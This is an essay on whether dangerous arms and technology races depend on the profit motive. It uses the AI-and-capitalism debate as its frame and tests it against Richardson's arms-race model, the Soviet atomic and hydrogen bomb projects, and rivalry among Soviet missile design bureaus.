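# Arms and technology races among non-capitalist states, and what they show about the profit motive

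## What the profit-motive explanation claims and how non-capitalist cases can test it

Arms races and technology races are contests in which rivals hurry to build something largely because others are building it. The atomic bomb, the long-range missile and the moon rocket all came out of such contests, and many writers now describe the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as another. Some think dangerous races arise because privately owned firms must compete for profit (the profit-motive explanation). Others think they arise because each rival fears falling behind and none can trust the others to stop, so it matters little who owns the laboratories (the coordination-failure explanation). Historical cases can help test these explanations because several dangerous races had participants with no private shareholders. These participants include the Soviet Union, which is the best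 known, Mao's China, and the kingdoms that armed against each other before capitalism existed.

### The dispute over AI and capitalism

Lovely (2024), in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a cover story for the American socialist magazine Jacobin, urged the left to take seriously the warning that AI could end in human extinction. In a section headed "Capitalism Makes It Worse", Lovely argued that companies in pursuit of profit would keep pushing risks onto people who had never agreed to bear them, and that market pressure would lead them to give AI systems more and more autonomy. Lovely's evidence included Google's rush to release a chatbot, over the objections of its own staff, after a rival's AI search engine alarmed the company. A developer at a leading laboratory also told Lovely that the people in charge wanted profit mainly as a way to raise money, but that the investors then pressed for it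 in earnest. The article ends by describing "capitalism versus humanity" as a contest between trillion-dollar companies and civil society groups.

When Lovely shared the article in an online forum, one reader objected that the Soviet Union was not capitalist, yet it developed nuclear and biological weapons and put enormous resources into rockets and military aircraft. In 1980 it spent a larger share of its national output on research and development than the United States did. It also seemed no more careful, the reader argued, pointing to the 1979 anthrax leak from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and the 1986 reactor explosion at Chernobyl. On this view, China's AI industry follows priorities that the state sets for security and growth, and would probably do so with or without markets.

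Lovely conceded part of this. The philosopher David Chalmers had made a similar point in an interview for the article, saying that socialist societies would also feel strong pressure to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as good as humans at almost any intellectual task. Still, Lovely thought it interesting that the leading laboratories were all corporations. A firm that can replace workers with machines cuts its costs, so it has a clear reason to hurry. A government has to balance many aims, and AGI might bring it growth and military advantage but reduce stability and popular support. Lovely also expected governments to be more willing than firms to pay to reduce risks to the whole of society.

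Another participant argued that AI progress depends on buying vast amounts of computing hardware, and that under capitalism whoever buys the hardware keeps the income from it. Planners could in theory spend a fifth of national output on computers, but they might have little reason to, since they would not personally gain much more than anyone else. The reader who had raised the Soviet case agreed that capitalism probably advances AI faster, but still objected that the difference seemed too small to make the economic system the main way of thinking about the danger.

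### Four claims about profit

People who blame races on profit may mean quite different things, and the Soviet case does not bear on all of them equally.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Necessity | Dangerous races occur only where there is competition for profit | One dangerous race without it |
| Sufficiency | Competition for profit is enough to produce a dangerous race | Firms that compete for profit without racing dangerously |
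| Aggravation | Competition for profit makes races faster or more dangerous | Comparisons in which races without it are just as fast and as dangerous |
| Main cause | Competition for profit is the chief reason for the present AI race | Evidence that the AI race would go on much the same without it |

A dangerous race without profit refutes the necessity claim but not the other three. Similarly, lung cancer in people who have never smoked shows that smoking is not the only cause, but it is not evidence about whether smoking raises the risk. The sufficiency claim is weak for reasons unrelated to the Soviet Union. Airlines compete hard for profit, yet flying has become very safe under rules that bind them all.

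The claim that the profit motive makes races worse is harder to settle, because it requires comparing races that differ mainly in the profit motive, and there have been few of those. The comparison would need to cover how fast each side moved, how much it spent, how often it had accidents, and whether it could stop. The claim that the profit motive is the main cause concerns a single race, the one in AI, which is still going on. We can learn from Soviet history what a state will do without private firms, and so how much of a race might survive their removal, but not what motivates the managers of an American AI company or the officials who deal with them.

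Lovely's heading, "makes it worse", is a version of the aggravation claim. The closing line is closer to the claim that the profit motive is a main cause. Lovely did not say in the article that the profit motive is necessary for a race, and came close to disowning that claim in the forum. The Soviet example therefore refutes a claim Lovely had not made, though a reader could easily infer it from "capitalism versus humanity". The example still matters for remedies, because if states without private firms race about as hard as states with them, removing profit from AI would improve safety less than its advocates hope.

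### Security competition and the Soviet system

Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, defines an arms race as an enduring rivalry between two hostile powers that prompts each to acquire military capability in competition with the other. The word "race" can mislead, because arming states have no finish line.

Security competition is rivalry between states that arm because each fears the other's strength, even if neither wants war. A government that builds missiles purely for protection still frightens its neighbor, which cannot be sure of their purpose. The neighbor builds its own missiles, and both states end up less safe. The political scientist John Herz named this trap the security dilemma in 1950. Game theorists often represent arming as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two states does better by arming, whatever the other does. Both therefore arm, although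 both would have preferred that neither had.

Firms can fall into the same trap. A company that delays a product for another six months of testing may lose its customers to one that does not. In that sense, competition for profit is a kind of coordination failure, and the two explanations overlap more than their supporters tend to admit. They differ on whether public ownership would solve the problem. It should remove the trap if the profit motive is the cause, but the trap would remain if fear and mistrust are enough to create it.

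The Soviet Union makes a good test because it had a command economy, in which the state owned industry and allocated resources by administrative order. The Communist Party's ruling committee, the Politburo, decided large questions, such as whether to build a new class of missile, and Party officials controlled important appointments throughout industry. The Council of Ministers, which was formally the government, issued the decrees, often jointly with the Party's Central Committee. Below it, each ministry ran a whole branch of industry. From 1953 the Ministry of Medium Machine Building was in charge of nuclear weapons, while other ministries were in charge of aircraft or ships. Gosplan, the state planning committee, divided materials and investment among the ministries, and from 1957 a Military-Industrial Commission coordinated those that worked on weapons. The ministries had their own factories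 and design bureaus. Each design bureau, led by a chief designer, developed weapons, rockets or aircraft, which the factories then produced. The armed forces, as the customer, set requirements and kept inspectors at the plants. Nobody in this system held shares. Soviet enterprises did report something called profit, but no owner could keep it or use it to sell the firm for more. Managers and designers worked for bonuses, promotion, honors and the favor of the Party.

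### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began to write equations for the causes of war while he was serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. His model of an arms race between two countries, A and B, consists of a pair:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x is A's level of arms, y is B's, and dx/dt is the rate at which A's level changes. The term ky means that A builds faster the more arms B has, and k measures how strongly A responds. The term −ax represents fatigue. Arms are expensive, so the more A already has, the more their cost slows further building. The constant g represents grievance, the arming that A would do even if B had no weapons. In the second equation, l, b and h are the corresponding constants for B.

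The race comes to rest when neither level is changing, which happens at x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl). If all the constants are positive, these levels are positive only when ab > kl, meaning the product of the two fatigue terms exceeds the product of the two reaction terms. The same condition makes the resting point stable, so both levels return to it after a disturbance.

To see why, suppose A adds one unit of arms for reasons of its own. B's resting level then rises by l/b, which in turn raises A's by kl/ab. If kl/ab is below one, each round of increases is smaller than the last and the race settles. If it is above one, each round is larger, and arms on both sides grow exponentially. Richardson thought such growth could lead to war; Smith notes that it could in principle lead to bankruptcy instead.

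The table's baseline is a symmetric case in which both countries have a reaction of 0.8, a fatigue of 1 and a grievance of 10. The two levels are then equal at rest, so the first equation becomes 0 = 0.8x − x + 10. This gives 0.2x = 10, and each side settles at 50 units. The other rows change one constant at a time to show how much the result depends on each.

| Reaction (k = l) | Fatigue (a = b) | Grievance (g = h) | Level at which each side settles |
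| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 15 | 75 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 10 | No stable level |

Raising grievance by half raises the level of arms by half. Cutting fatigue by a tenth doubles the level of arms. Cutting fatigue to 0.7 breaks the stability condition, because ab is then 0.49 and kl is 0.64, and the race never settles. Less fatigue can therefore turn a race that settles into one that runs away, while more grievance alone can only make the race bigger.

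Neither equation has a term for who owns the factories. A and B could be two capitalist democracies, two communist states or two ancient kingdoms, and the same numbers would give the same race. But profit could still affect the constants. Arms manufacturers that lobby for orders and exaggerate the enemy's strength would raise g. The title of Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* suggests a possible parallel in today's AI industry. Firms that wear down a country's resistance to the cost would lower a. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies, describes something similar when it objects that talk of an arms race makes any restraint on those companies look unpatriotic. So the model is compatible with the aggravation claim. It also makes that claim more specific, since profit interests that lower fatigue could do far more harm than those that add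 to grievance.

The same reasoning applies to a command economy. Fatigue depends on whether the people who bear the cost can influence the government, and Soviet citizens had neither competitive elections nor a free press through which to object to the military budget. A dictatorship can therefore produce a low fatigue coefficient, *a*, just as a lobby can.

Richardson left ownership out of his model without testing whether it matters, so its absence is not evidence that it doesn't. The model itself has only modest support. Richardson compared it with the military spending of the two European alliances between 1908 and 1914, found exponential growth, and took that as a sign that the equations were right. Smith points out that a military-industrial complex inside each country could produce the same growth without any reaction to the other side, and so could a common response to some third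 country. Later statistical work has found limited evidence of stable equations of Richardson's type. The model seemed to fit India and Pakistan well from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

Some researchers reject the idea that arms races are driven by action and reaction. Dieter Senghaas, whom Smith quotes, held that research on the history of individual weapons made this highly doubtful, and that each country's own armaments policy drove the race. If Senghaas is right, the security dilemma explains less than its supporters think, and domestic interests, which need not be private, explain more. Records of what the people in charge feared and what they stood to gain are better evidence on this question than spending totals, which look much the same under either explanation.

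### The problem of outside pressure

The Soviet Union is a seriously flawed test case because its main rival was the richest capitalist country in the world. A defender of the profit-motive explanation can say that American firms and their political allies drove the race, and that Moscow only kept up to avoid being at their mercy. On this account, the Soviet bomb is not a counterexample to the necessity claim, because competition for profit was present on the American side all along. Some Marxists go further and hold that the Soviet state was itself a kind of capitalist.

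Richardson's equations show that the reply is coherent. Suppose the reaction stays at 0.8 and the fatigue at 1 for both countries, but A has all the grievance (g = 10 and h = 0), and that grievance comes entirely from its arms manufacturers. A then settles at about 28 units and B at about 22. B has no profit motive and no grievance of its own, yet it arms to four-fifths of A's level. Without A's grievance, both countries would go down to zero. In this example, an observer who looked only at B would see a socialist state arming heavily and might wrongly conclude that capitalism had nothing to do with it.

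But a defender who replies this way concedes that a state without private profit will race once it has an armed rival, and can do so at nearly the rival's level. Abolishing private ownership in one country would then not get that country out of the race. The defender can still maintain that the race would end if capitalism ended everywhere, but Soviet conduct toward the United States can neither confirm nor refute that claim.

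Other cases reduce the defect, but each has drawbacks. The Soviet Union and China, whose troops fought on their border in 1969, both had command economies and ruling communist parties, but both also had to consider the United States. The states of Warring States China and the Hellenistic kingdoms that followed Alexander the Great avoid the defect more fully, since there were no capitalist powers for them to react to. But their weapons were crossbows and war galleys, which are a weak basis for comparison with nuclear weapons or AI.

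Soviet design bureaus competed with one another for missile and space projects. American pressure may explain why Soviet leaders wanted a missile, but it does not by itself explain why two state organizations would fight over who designed it. The last years of the Cold War also test the role of American pressure. If capitalist pressure left Soviet leaders no choice but to match each American program, Mikhail Gorbachev should not have been able to stop while those programs continued.

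## The Soviet atomic bomb: evidence from archives and participants

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, four years after American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. No private owner stood to gain from the Soviet bomb, so the project is a good case for studying what besides profit drives a state to build such a weapon. Much of what historians know about it comes from David Holloway of Stanford University, who interviewed several of the Soviet weapon designers and published *Stalin and the Bomb* in 1994. Russia has released many more documents since then. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway said he would change some things in the book but not its fundamental story.

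### A small project in wartime

Soviet physicists had the idea of an atomic bomb before any country had built one. In 1941 Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich calculated that about ten kilograms of fissile material would be enough for an explosive chain reaction. Germany invaded in June, before they could publish the result, and most Soviet nuclear research stopped. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who later led the bomb project, spent that autumn protecting ships of the Black Sea Fleet against magnetic mines.

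In July 1941 the MAUD Committee, a group of British physicists, told its government that a bomb was feasible with about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium (uranium with much more of the isotope that splits most readily). The report helped to persuade Churchill and Roosevelt to go ahead. A Soviet agent in London got it to Moscow by October, but nobody there acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and a bomb that might be ready in two or three years was no help. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, also thought that the London spies' material was too good and might be a trap. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995) quotes a Soviet intelligence officer who recalled Beria's fear that the enemy wanted to lure the country into huge spending on work with no future. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg 2001), an economist's study based on Russian publications, attributes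 the same suspicion to Stalin. Both men seem to have worried more about being tricked into a wasteful project than about falling behind in a real arms race.

Reports of German work on a bomb then reached Stalin by another route. On September 28, 1942, the State Defense Committee, the small group that ran the country during the war, ordered the Academy of Sciences to restart nuclear research. The order required only a report on whether a uranium bomb was possible (*On the Organization of Work on Uranium*, 1942, Wilson Center Digital Archive). Kurchatov took charge in early 1943. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) lists his starting resources, including 20 kilograms of uranium, two lathes and 30,000 rubles. By the end of April 1944, the laboratory had 74 employees, 25 of them scientists.

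Kurchatov knew how far behind the Soviet project was because he was reading thousands of pages of stolen material. Kurchatov (1944), in *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*, told Beria that foreign governments had concentrated scientific and engineering power on the problem on an unprecedented scale, while the Soviet situation remained "completely unsatisfactory". Beria took over the project that December, but in May 1945 he and Kurchatov asked for only about 400 more people for the laboratory. By then American scientists were two months from a test, and Soviet agents soon reported its expected date and yield.

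This fits poorly with a simple version of the coordination-failure explanation. Soviet leaders had excellent evidence that other countries were building a decisive weapon, and for almost four years they did very little about it. They had good reasons, since Britain and the United States were allies, Germany was the immediate danger, and Stalin and Beria doubted their own spies. But a rival's program evidently did not start a race until Soviet leaders believed it was real and felt threatened by it. Kurchatov's letter also asked for a larger budget, much as arms companies do, and it did not lead to a crash program.

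### The Special Committee

Stalin knew about the American project, but the destruction of Hiroshima on August 6, 1945 still seems to have shocked him. Two weeks later he signed a decree that made the bomb the state's highest priority. The decree, available in the Wilson Center Digital Archive as *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op* (1945), created a nine-member Special Committee under Beria, which included Nikolai Voznesensky, the head of Gosplan, and two physicists, Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa. The committee decided how much money, labor and material the project required, and Gosplan had to enter these amounts in the plan. No outside organization could interfere in the work or ask about it without special permission. Beria also received control of all atomic intelligence. A new body, the First Chief Directorate, ran the mines, laboratories and factories, and in 1953 it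 became the Ministry of Medium Machine Building.

*Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program* (1946) records a meeting at which Stalin told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and not to look for the cheapest paths. In a command economy, this amounted to first claim on the country's resources. The war had just killed 26 or 27 million Soviet people and ruined the western part of the country.

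Uranium was the worst shortage. In April 1945 the mines in Soviet Central Asia had 565 workers, and donkeys and sometimes camels carried the ore along mountain paths. Shamberg reports that by 1950 the Central Asian mining organization employed more than 18,000 people and produced 258 tons of uranium in a year. Eastern Europe, mainly East Germany, supplied about 1,620 tons.

The whole workforce numbered over 600,000 in 1951, according to official figures that Holloway cites. About 200,000 of them mined uranium in Eastern Europe, over 100,000 prospected or mined in the Soviet Union, over 200,000 worked in construction, and about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the plants that made plutonium and enriched uranium. In 1950, the CIA had estimated the workforce at up to 460,000.

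A large share of the builders were prisoners. About 45,000 people built the plutonium complex near Chelyabinsk in 1947 and 1948, most of them prisoners by Shamberg's account. Another 7,000 prisoners worked on the uranium enrichment plant in the Urals, where a prisoner who exceeded the daily quota by enough could count that day as three days of the sentence. Holloway found that the state freed very few of the prisoners who mined uranium in Central Asia, even after they had served their time. Labor is a better measure of the project's cost than rubles, since officials set Soviet prices and prisoners earned little or nothing. The haste did other harm too. In *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, a review of a book by an industry veteran, Holloway (2004) mentions environmental damage and neglect of workers' health.

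Espionage saved time, though less than many people supposed in 1949. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who spied at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American design because they were under pressure to work quickly. Khariton's team still rechecked everything, since Fuchs might have been wrong or lying. Carnegie Quarterly gives 1951 or 1952 as the best estimate of when the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without this intelligence. Kovalchuk and colleagues, who work at the institute that grew out of Kurchatov's laboratory, think the intelligence saved about a year.

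The test of August 1949 surprised Washington, where many had expected the American nuclear monopoly to last years longer. Kurchatov had first promised a bomb in 1947, so the test was about two years behind the Soviet plan.

### Fear, orders and rewards

Stalin feared coercion more than attack. In a 1995 review of Holloway's book for The New York Review of Books, the physicist Rudolf Peierls quotes its conclusion that the immediate threat Stalin saw "was not military, but the threat of atomic diplomacy". Stalin expected the United States to use its monopoly to impose a postwar settlement. The director of the Central Asian mines recalled Stalin saying that the Americans would have enough bombs in about five years to dictate conditions, and that the Soviet Union needed its own by then.

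Kovalchuk and colleagues go further, saying it was obvious to Soviet leaders that their country would probably be the next target. Holloway's account fits the leaders' behavior better. Stalin demobilized much of the army between 1945 and 1947, which would have been strange if he expected an attack. He did foresee another world war, but in twenty or thirty years.

Stalin took that forecast from Lenin, who taught that rivalry among capitalist powers would lead to war and draw the Soviet Union in. So Stalin himself would have blamed capitalism for the danger. That is good evidence of what he believed, but not that he was right. He expected Germany and Japan to rise again and start the next war, and, according to Holloway, did not foresee how completely the United States would dominate the capitalist world.

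Ambition within the leadership may also have mattered. Holloway describes Beria as a man who always wanted more to control, and the project gave him an industrial empire. The review *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb* objects that Holloway assumes Stalin made all the key decisions and says little about leadership politics. If this is right, the usual account may understate how much officials gained from the race.

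Success and failure had large personal consequences for the people who did the work. At the meeting in January 1946, Stalin worried that Soviet scientists lived badly. According to Kurchatov's notes, he said that even after such a war the state could let several thousand people live "better than very well", with country houses and cars. The leading designers became Heroes of Socialist Labor after the first test, as did Nikolaus Riehl, a German chemist who had helped produce pure uranium metal.

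Beria's threats were just as concrete. When the enrichment plant failed to work in 1948, he gave its specialists three months to fix it and told them to "prepare rusks", dried bread for prison. He also did not trust the scientists to report honestly, and after the 1949 explosion he asked a physicist who had watched the American tests of 1946 whether it looked the same. According to Peierls, Beria had a list of scientists to arrest if the test failed. In a well-known version of the story, he used the same list to hand out honors, giving the highest award to those he would have shot. Holloway noted in 2018 that nobody had found such a list. He doubted it existed but thought the story showed how the scientists understood their position.

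Some people refused. Andrei Sakharov, later a designer of the hydrogen bomb, turned down a couple of invitations to join the atomic project. Kapitsa wrote to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who waved the baton but couldn't read the score. Kapitsa lost his seat on the Special Committee and then his institute, but Beria did not arrest him. Most of those who stayed seem to have believed in the work. Sakharov wrote in 1988 that he and his colleagues had thought it "absolutely necessary as a means of achieving a balance in the world".

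The Soviet bomb project was not run for profit, but its engineers' personal fortunes still depended on speed. An engineer who could be sent to a prison camp for failure or given a country house for success had at least as much reason to hurry as a manager whose bonus depends on a product launch.

### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear weapon, uses an atomic bomb to set off the fusion of light elements and can be hundreds of times as powerful. Its history is the clearest evidence of how the two programs affected each other.

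In 1948 Fuchs passed on American ideas for a hydrogen bomb from a conference at Los Alamos two years earlier. The Soviet leadership set two groups of physicists to work on such a bomb. Zeldovich's group saw the intelligence, but the design it described turned out not to work. Sakharov, who was in Igor Tamm's group and had not seen the intelligence, came up with an original design, the "layer cake", which alternated layers of fissile material and fusion fuel. A conference in the summer of 1949 recommended going ahead, but Beria was preoccupied with the first atomic test and did not act on the recommendation.

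On January 31, 1950, President Truman announced that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb. Beria promptly asked Kurchatov and others for draft decrees, and Stalin signed them before the end of February. Holloway, who summarizes the pattern as "They have this, we must have this," reports that Beria's covering letter conceded that the weapon would be difficult and expensive but argued that the Soviet Union needed one because its enemy would have one.

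American reasoning was similar. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), notes that supporters of the hydrogen bomb won the argument in Washington by warning that the Soviet Union might already be ahead. They had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb program until its first test in 1953. Each government assumed the worst about the other and acted on that assumption, which is close to a textbook coordination failure.

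A reviewer of Holloway's book in The Independent thought American restraint would not have stopped the Soviet hydrogen bomb, because "Soviet research was advancing under its own momentum." The dates only partly support this. Soviet physicists were already at work before Truman's announcement, but the recommendation to build the bomb had been waiting for months, and the leadership took it up within weeks of the announcement. Perhaps Beria would have returned to it anyway once the atomic bomb was finished. On the available evidence, Truman's decision affected when the Soviet program became urgent, but it is harder to tell whether it affected the final outcome.

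The Soviet Union tested the layer cake in August 1953, at about 400 kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT). The United States had set off a ten-megaton device, code-named Mike, in November 1952. In 1996 Holloway listed Mike among the events that made Soviet work more urgent. A memorandum to Georgy Malenkov, who became prime minister when Stalin died, has since shown that Soviet officials did not know how large the explosion was and were not sure it was thermonuclear. The American tests of spring 1954 made a much stronger impression. Soviet designers then designed a two-stage weapon similar to the American one, and tested it at 1.6 megatons in November 1955.

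In 1949 the American government's own scientific advisers opposed the hydrogen bomb, partly on moral grounds, but they were overruled. Holloway found no similar opposition among Soviet scientists before the 1955 test. They felt that the real responsibility lay with the Americans, who had built and used the atomic bomb first. Objecting openly would also have been dangerous in the Soviet Union.

### Profit in the Manhattan Project

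The American bomb was also a government project. The United States began the Manhattan Project largely from fear of a German bomb and put an army general, Leslie Groves, in charge. Companies built and operated many of its plants under contract. The most important of these companies for the profit-motive explanation is DuPont, the chemical company that built the Hanford plant in Washington State, which made the plutonium for the first test and the Nagasaki bomb.

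DuPont worked on the American bomb for its costs plus one dollar. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the making of the bomb, adds that the company offered all its patents to the government and promised to stay out of the bomb business after the war. It was still smarting from charges that it had profiteered in the First World War. According to Groves's memoir, as reposted in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial*, DuPont had wanted no fee, and the contract included the dollar "for purely legal reasons". The government covered the company's losses and took responsibility for the unusual hazards.

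DuPont was not eager either, and Groves had to assure its executives that the President considered the bomb essential to the country's defense. Crawford Greenewalt, later the company's president, recalled in a Nuclear Museum account that it then became "a question of patriotic duty". In 1950 DuPont agreed to build a plant for the hydrogen bomb on the same terms. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that Greenewalt said the company had not wanted this job either, and attributed part of its reluctance to fear of the label "merchant of death".

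The fee was tiny for a plant that cost $350 million, but DuPont was one contractor among many, and its terms don't show what the others earned. A company can also gain experience, staff and official goodwill from work that pays nothing. Still, at Hanford the state pushed for the work and DuPont hesitated, partly because a reputation for profiting from weapons was bad for business. So the first Soviet bomb cannot have been a response to American profit seeking in any simple sense. A Marxist can still argue that the American state was protecting a capitalist order, whatever DuPont earned, but that is a theory about states, and it cannot rely on the greed of arms makers.

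### Would Stalin have built the bomb anyway?

The word "race" describes Soviet and American work on the bomb much better after 1949, when both governments knew that they had a competitor, than between 1945 and 1949. In those earlier years the Soviet Union was trying to end an American monopoly that many Americans thought was safe. Groves did try to protect it. American troops removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany due to come under Soviet occupation, and in December 1945 he claimed that the United States controlled some 90 percent of the world's uranium and thorium. A Soviet team found another 100 tons of uranium compounds in Germany, which Kurchatov reckoned saved a year on the first experimental reactor.

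Holloway asks whether things would have gone differently if Truman had told Stalin plainly about the bomb before using it. He thinks relations might have been less hostile, but Stalin "would still have wanted a bomb". He writes that Stalin saw the danger as the American monopoly rather than the bomb itself, and that the obvious remedy was a Soviet bomb. Holloway's counterfactual changes only the diplomacy and assumes that the American weapon already existed.

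The evidence is mixed on whether the Soviet Union would have built a bomb if the United States had not. It had capable physicists, had authorized a study in 1942, when nobody had a bomb, and after the war also invested heavily in rockets, radar and jet engines for a conflict that Stalin thought was decades away. A government with those plans would probably have developed nuclear weapons eventually. But Holloway estimates that the whole project had about a thousand people, or perhaps fewer, in early 1945, even though Soviet leaders knew what their allies were doing. Without an American bomb, the Soviet project would most likely have been later and slower, though this is a guess.

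The archives document dates, orders, numbers and the reasons officials gave one another better than they document private intentions. In 1996 the Russian Presidential Archive, which holds the papers of the top leadership, was still closed to foreign scholars. In his letters to Stalin, Beria gave reasons that would justify the expense, and the American threat was the best justification available. Participants' memories are no more reliable. At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a weapon of unusual force. Truman remembered Stalin saying he hoped it would be used against Japan, the British foreign secretary remembered a "thank you", and Stalin's interpreter remembered only a nod.

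Documents cannot show what Stalin would have done in a world without capitalist powers. Every state strong enough to threaten the Soviet Union in 1945 was capitalist, so his stated reasons for wanting the bomb cannot tell us whether he feared those states for their economic system or for their strength. China's bomb comes closer to separating these motives, because a communist government finished it after its Soviet ally had withdrawn its help.

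## Rival design bureaus in the Soviet missile and moon programs

The missile and space programs are a better example of competition between Soviet organizations than the bomb project, because several design bureaus wanted the same work. Beria ran the bomb project as a single program with first claim on the country's resources. Sergei Korolev's bureau near Moscow launched the first satellite in 1957 and the first human into space in 1961. By then Vladimir Chelomei, also near Moscow, and Mikhail Yangel, in the Ukrainian city of Dnepropetrovsk, were competing with Korolev to build both missiles and spacecraft. All three needed to stay on good terms with Valentin Glushko, who headed the leading rocket engine bureau.

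In *Fighting Each Other*, Siddiqi (2014) examines the design bureaus' quarrels through the case of the N1, the giant rocket that the Soviet Union hoped would land a cosmonaut on the moon. The public learned of the rocket only in 1989, when the newspaper Izvestia printed an article that censors had repeatedly rejected.

### How a chief designer won work

In principle, the armed forces stated what they needed, two or more bureaus submitted designs, and they chose the best. Siddiqi calls this a quasi-market, since the sellers had to compete even though the state owned both them and the buyer. The practice went back to the 1930s. In reality, designers often thought of a project first and then looked for a customer.

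A powerful patron helped a designer a great deal. Yangel worked in the city where Leonid Brezhnev, who succeeded Nikita Khrushchev as Soviet leader in 1964, had once been a regional Party secretary. Chelomei hired Khrushchev's son Sergei, an engineer, in 1958, and according to Invention & Technology's *How The Soviets Didn’t Beat Us To The Moon*, this gave Chelomei regular access to Khrushchev. Korolev had the support of Dmitri Ustinov, who had been minister of armaments. After one of his missiles carried a live nuclear warhead in a 1956 test, Korolev could also telephone Khrushchev directly.

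If the lobbying worked, the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers issued a joint decree assigning the work. But a decree did not guarantee that the work would be done. Sergei Khrushchev recalled that no director could carry out all of the government's decrees, so each had to judge which ones he could safely put aside (quoted in Erickson, 2018, *Revisiting the U.S.-Soviet space race*).

Siddiqi found that designers wildly exaggerated what their systems could do, promised unrealistic dates and warned that the Americans were ahead. Officials of the Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated weapons work, mostly came from the missile industry and had little idea how to evaluate proposals such as Chelomei's for a winged Mars ship with ion engines. They also feared offending a designer's patrons. As a result, they often approved several proposals for the same job.

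None of these men could get rich by owning a bureau, but each bureau needed a steady supply of large contracts to do well, and often to survive. In the late 1950s, Khrushchev's enthusiasm for rockets led him to cut the work of aircraft designers. Several aviation bureaus then sought contracts from Korolev and other missile designers, much as private firms would have done after losing their main customer.

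### The quarrel over propellants

In June 1960 the leadership approved a rocket that would weigh 1,000 to 2,000 tons at launch and put 60 to 80 tons into orbit. Korolev wanted it for exploring the moon and planets. To get it approved, he and his associates added military uses to the decree, such as "space battle stations", although the armed forces had not asked for any such uses. That September a general in charge of missile procurement asked him what military use a 75-ton spaceship could possibly have.

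The main technical choice was which propellants to use. Liquid oxygen and kerosene give more push per kilogram, but the oxygen boils away unless it stays below −183 °C. Korolev's first intercontinental missile used this combination and could take 20 hours to prepare for launch. Nitrogen tetroxide and a hydrazine fuel called UDMH are less efficient and highly toxic, but they can be stored at ordinary temperatures and ignite on contact. The armed forces preferred them because a missile that uses them can stand fueled in its silo for long periods.

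Korolev wanted oxygen engines for the N1. Glushko had moved his bureau to storable propellants after its large oxygen engines kept exploding on the test stand in the early 1950s. He also had a somewhat commercial reason to prefer storable propellants, because he could offer the same engines for the N1 and for one of Chelomei's military rockets.

Korolev and Glushko had known each other since the early 1930s. They had to denounce each other during Stalin's purges, and later worked together in a prison camp for engineers, with Korolev as Glushko's deputy. They stayed on respectful terms until the 1950s, when Glushko repeatedly delivered engines late or refused to build them. In 1959 Korolev asked Brezhnev, who was supervising the missile program for the Party, to reassign a missile engine from Glushko to Nikolai Kuznetsov, an aircraft engine designer who had never built a rocket engine. The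 request failed, but in 1961 Korolev gave Kuznetsov money to develop engines for the N1 in parallel with Glushko's.

In July 1962 Khrushchev had a commission under Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, review the N1 for two weeks. Glushko and Korolev disagreed about the price of propellants. Glushko maintained that cooling made liquid oxygen several times more expensive than it looked. Korolev put the initial investment at 8.1 million rubles for oxygen and kerosene and 18.9 million for storable propellants. Glushko also pointed out that the newest American missiles were changing to storable propellants, and Korolev replied that 95 percent of American work on rocket engines used liquid oxygen.

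The commission voted unanimously for Kuznetsov's engines. Glushko then refused to make oxygen engines for the N1. Khrushchev invited both men and their wives to his country house to make peace, but failed. The largest rocket in Soviet history therefore depended on a bureau that had never flown a rocket engine. According to Siddiqi, Glushko could refuse because the armed forces needed his missile engines too much for anyone to challenge him.

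### Two moon programs and a third rocket

President Kennedy committed the United States to a moon landing in May 1961. Soviet leaders did not commit to one for more than three years. When Korolev presented a landing plan in June 1963, Khrushchev lost enthusiasm on hearing that it would cost the equivalent of $40 billion. In May 1964, the United States put an unmanned test version of its Apollo spacecraft into orbit. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race*, this flight alarmed Soviet managers more than any other. Khrushchev approved a landing program on August 3, 1964.

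The decision also preserved the division between the designers. Korolev was to land a cosmonaut on the moon with the N1, while Chelomei was to send cosmonauts around it using his own rocket and spacecraft. According to Siddiqi's earlier history of the Soviet program, *Challenge to Apollo* (NASA, 2000), Korolev asked the government a year later to stop Chelomei's project and concentrate everything on the N1. This would have restored Korolev's own monopoly, but it also made some sense. The government instead ordered Korolev to build a spacecraft for Chelomei's rocket, later known as Proton, partly because it wanted a flight around the moon in time for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1917 revolution. The project ended in 1970 after eleven launches without a crew.

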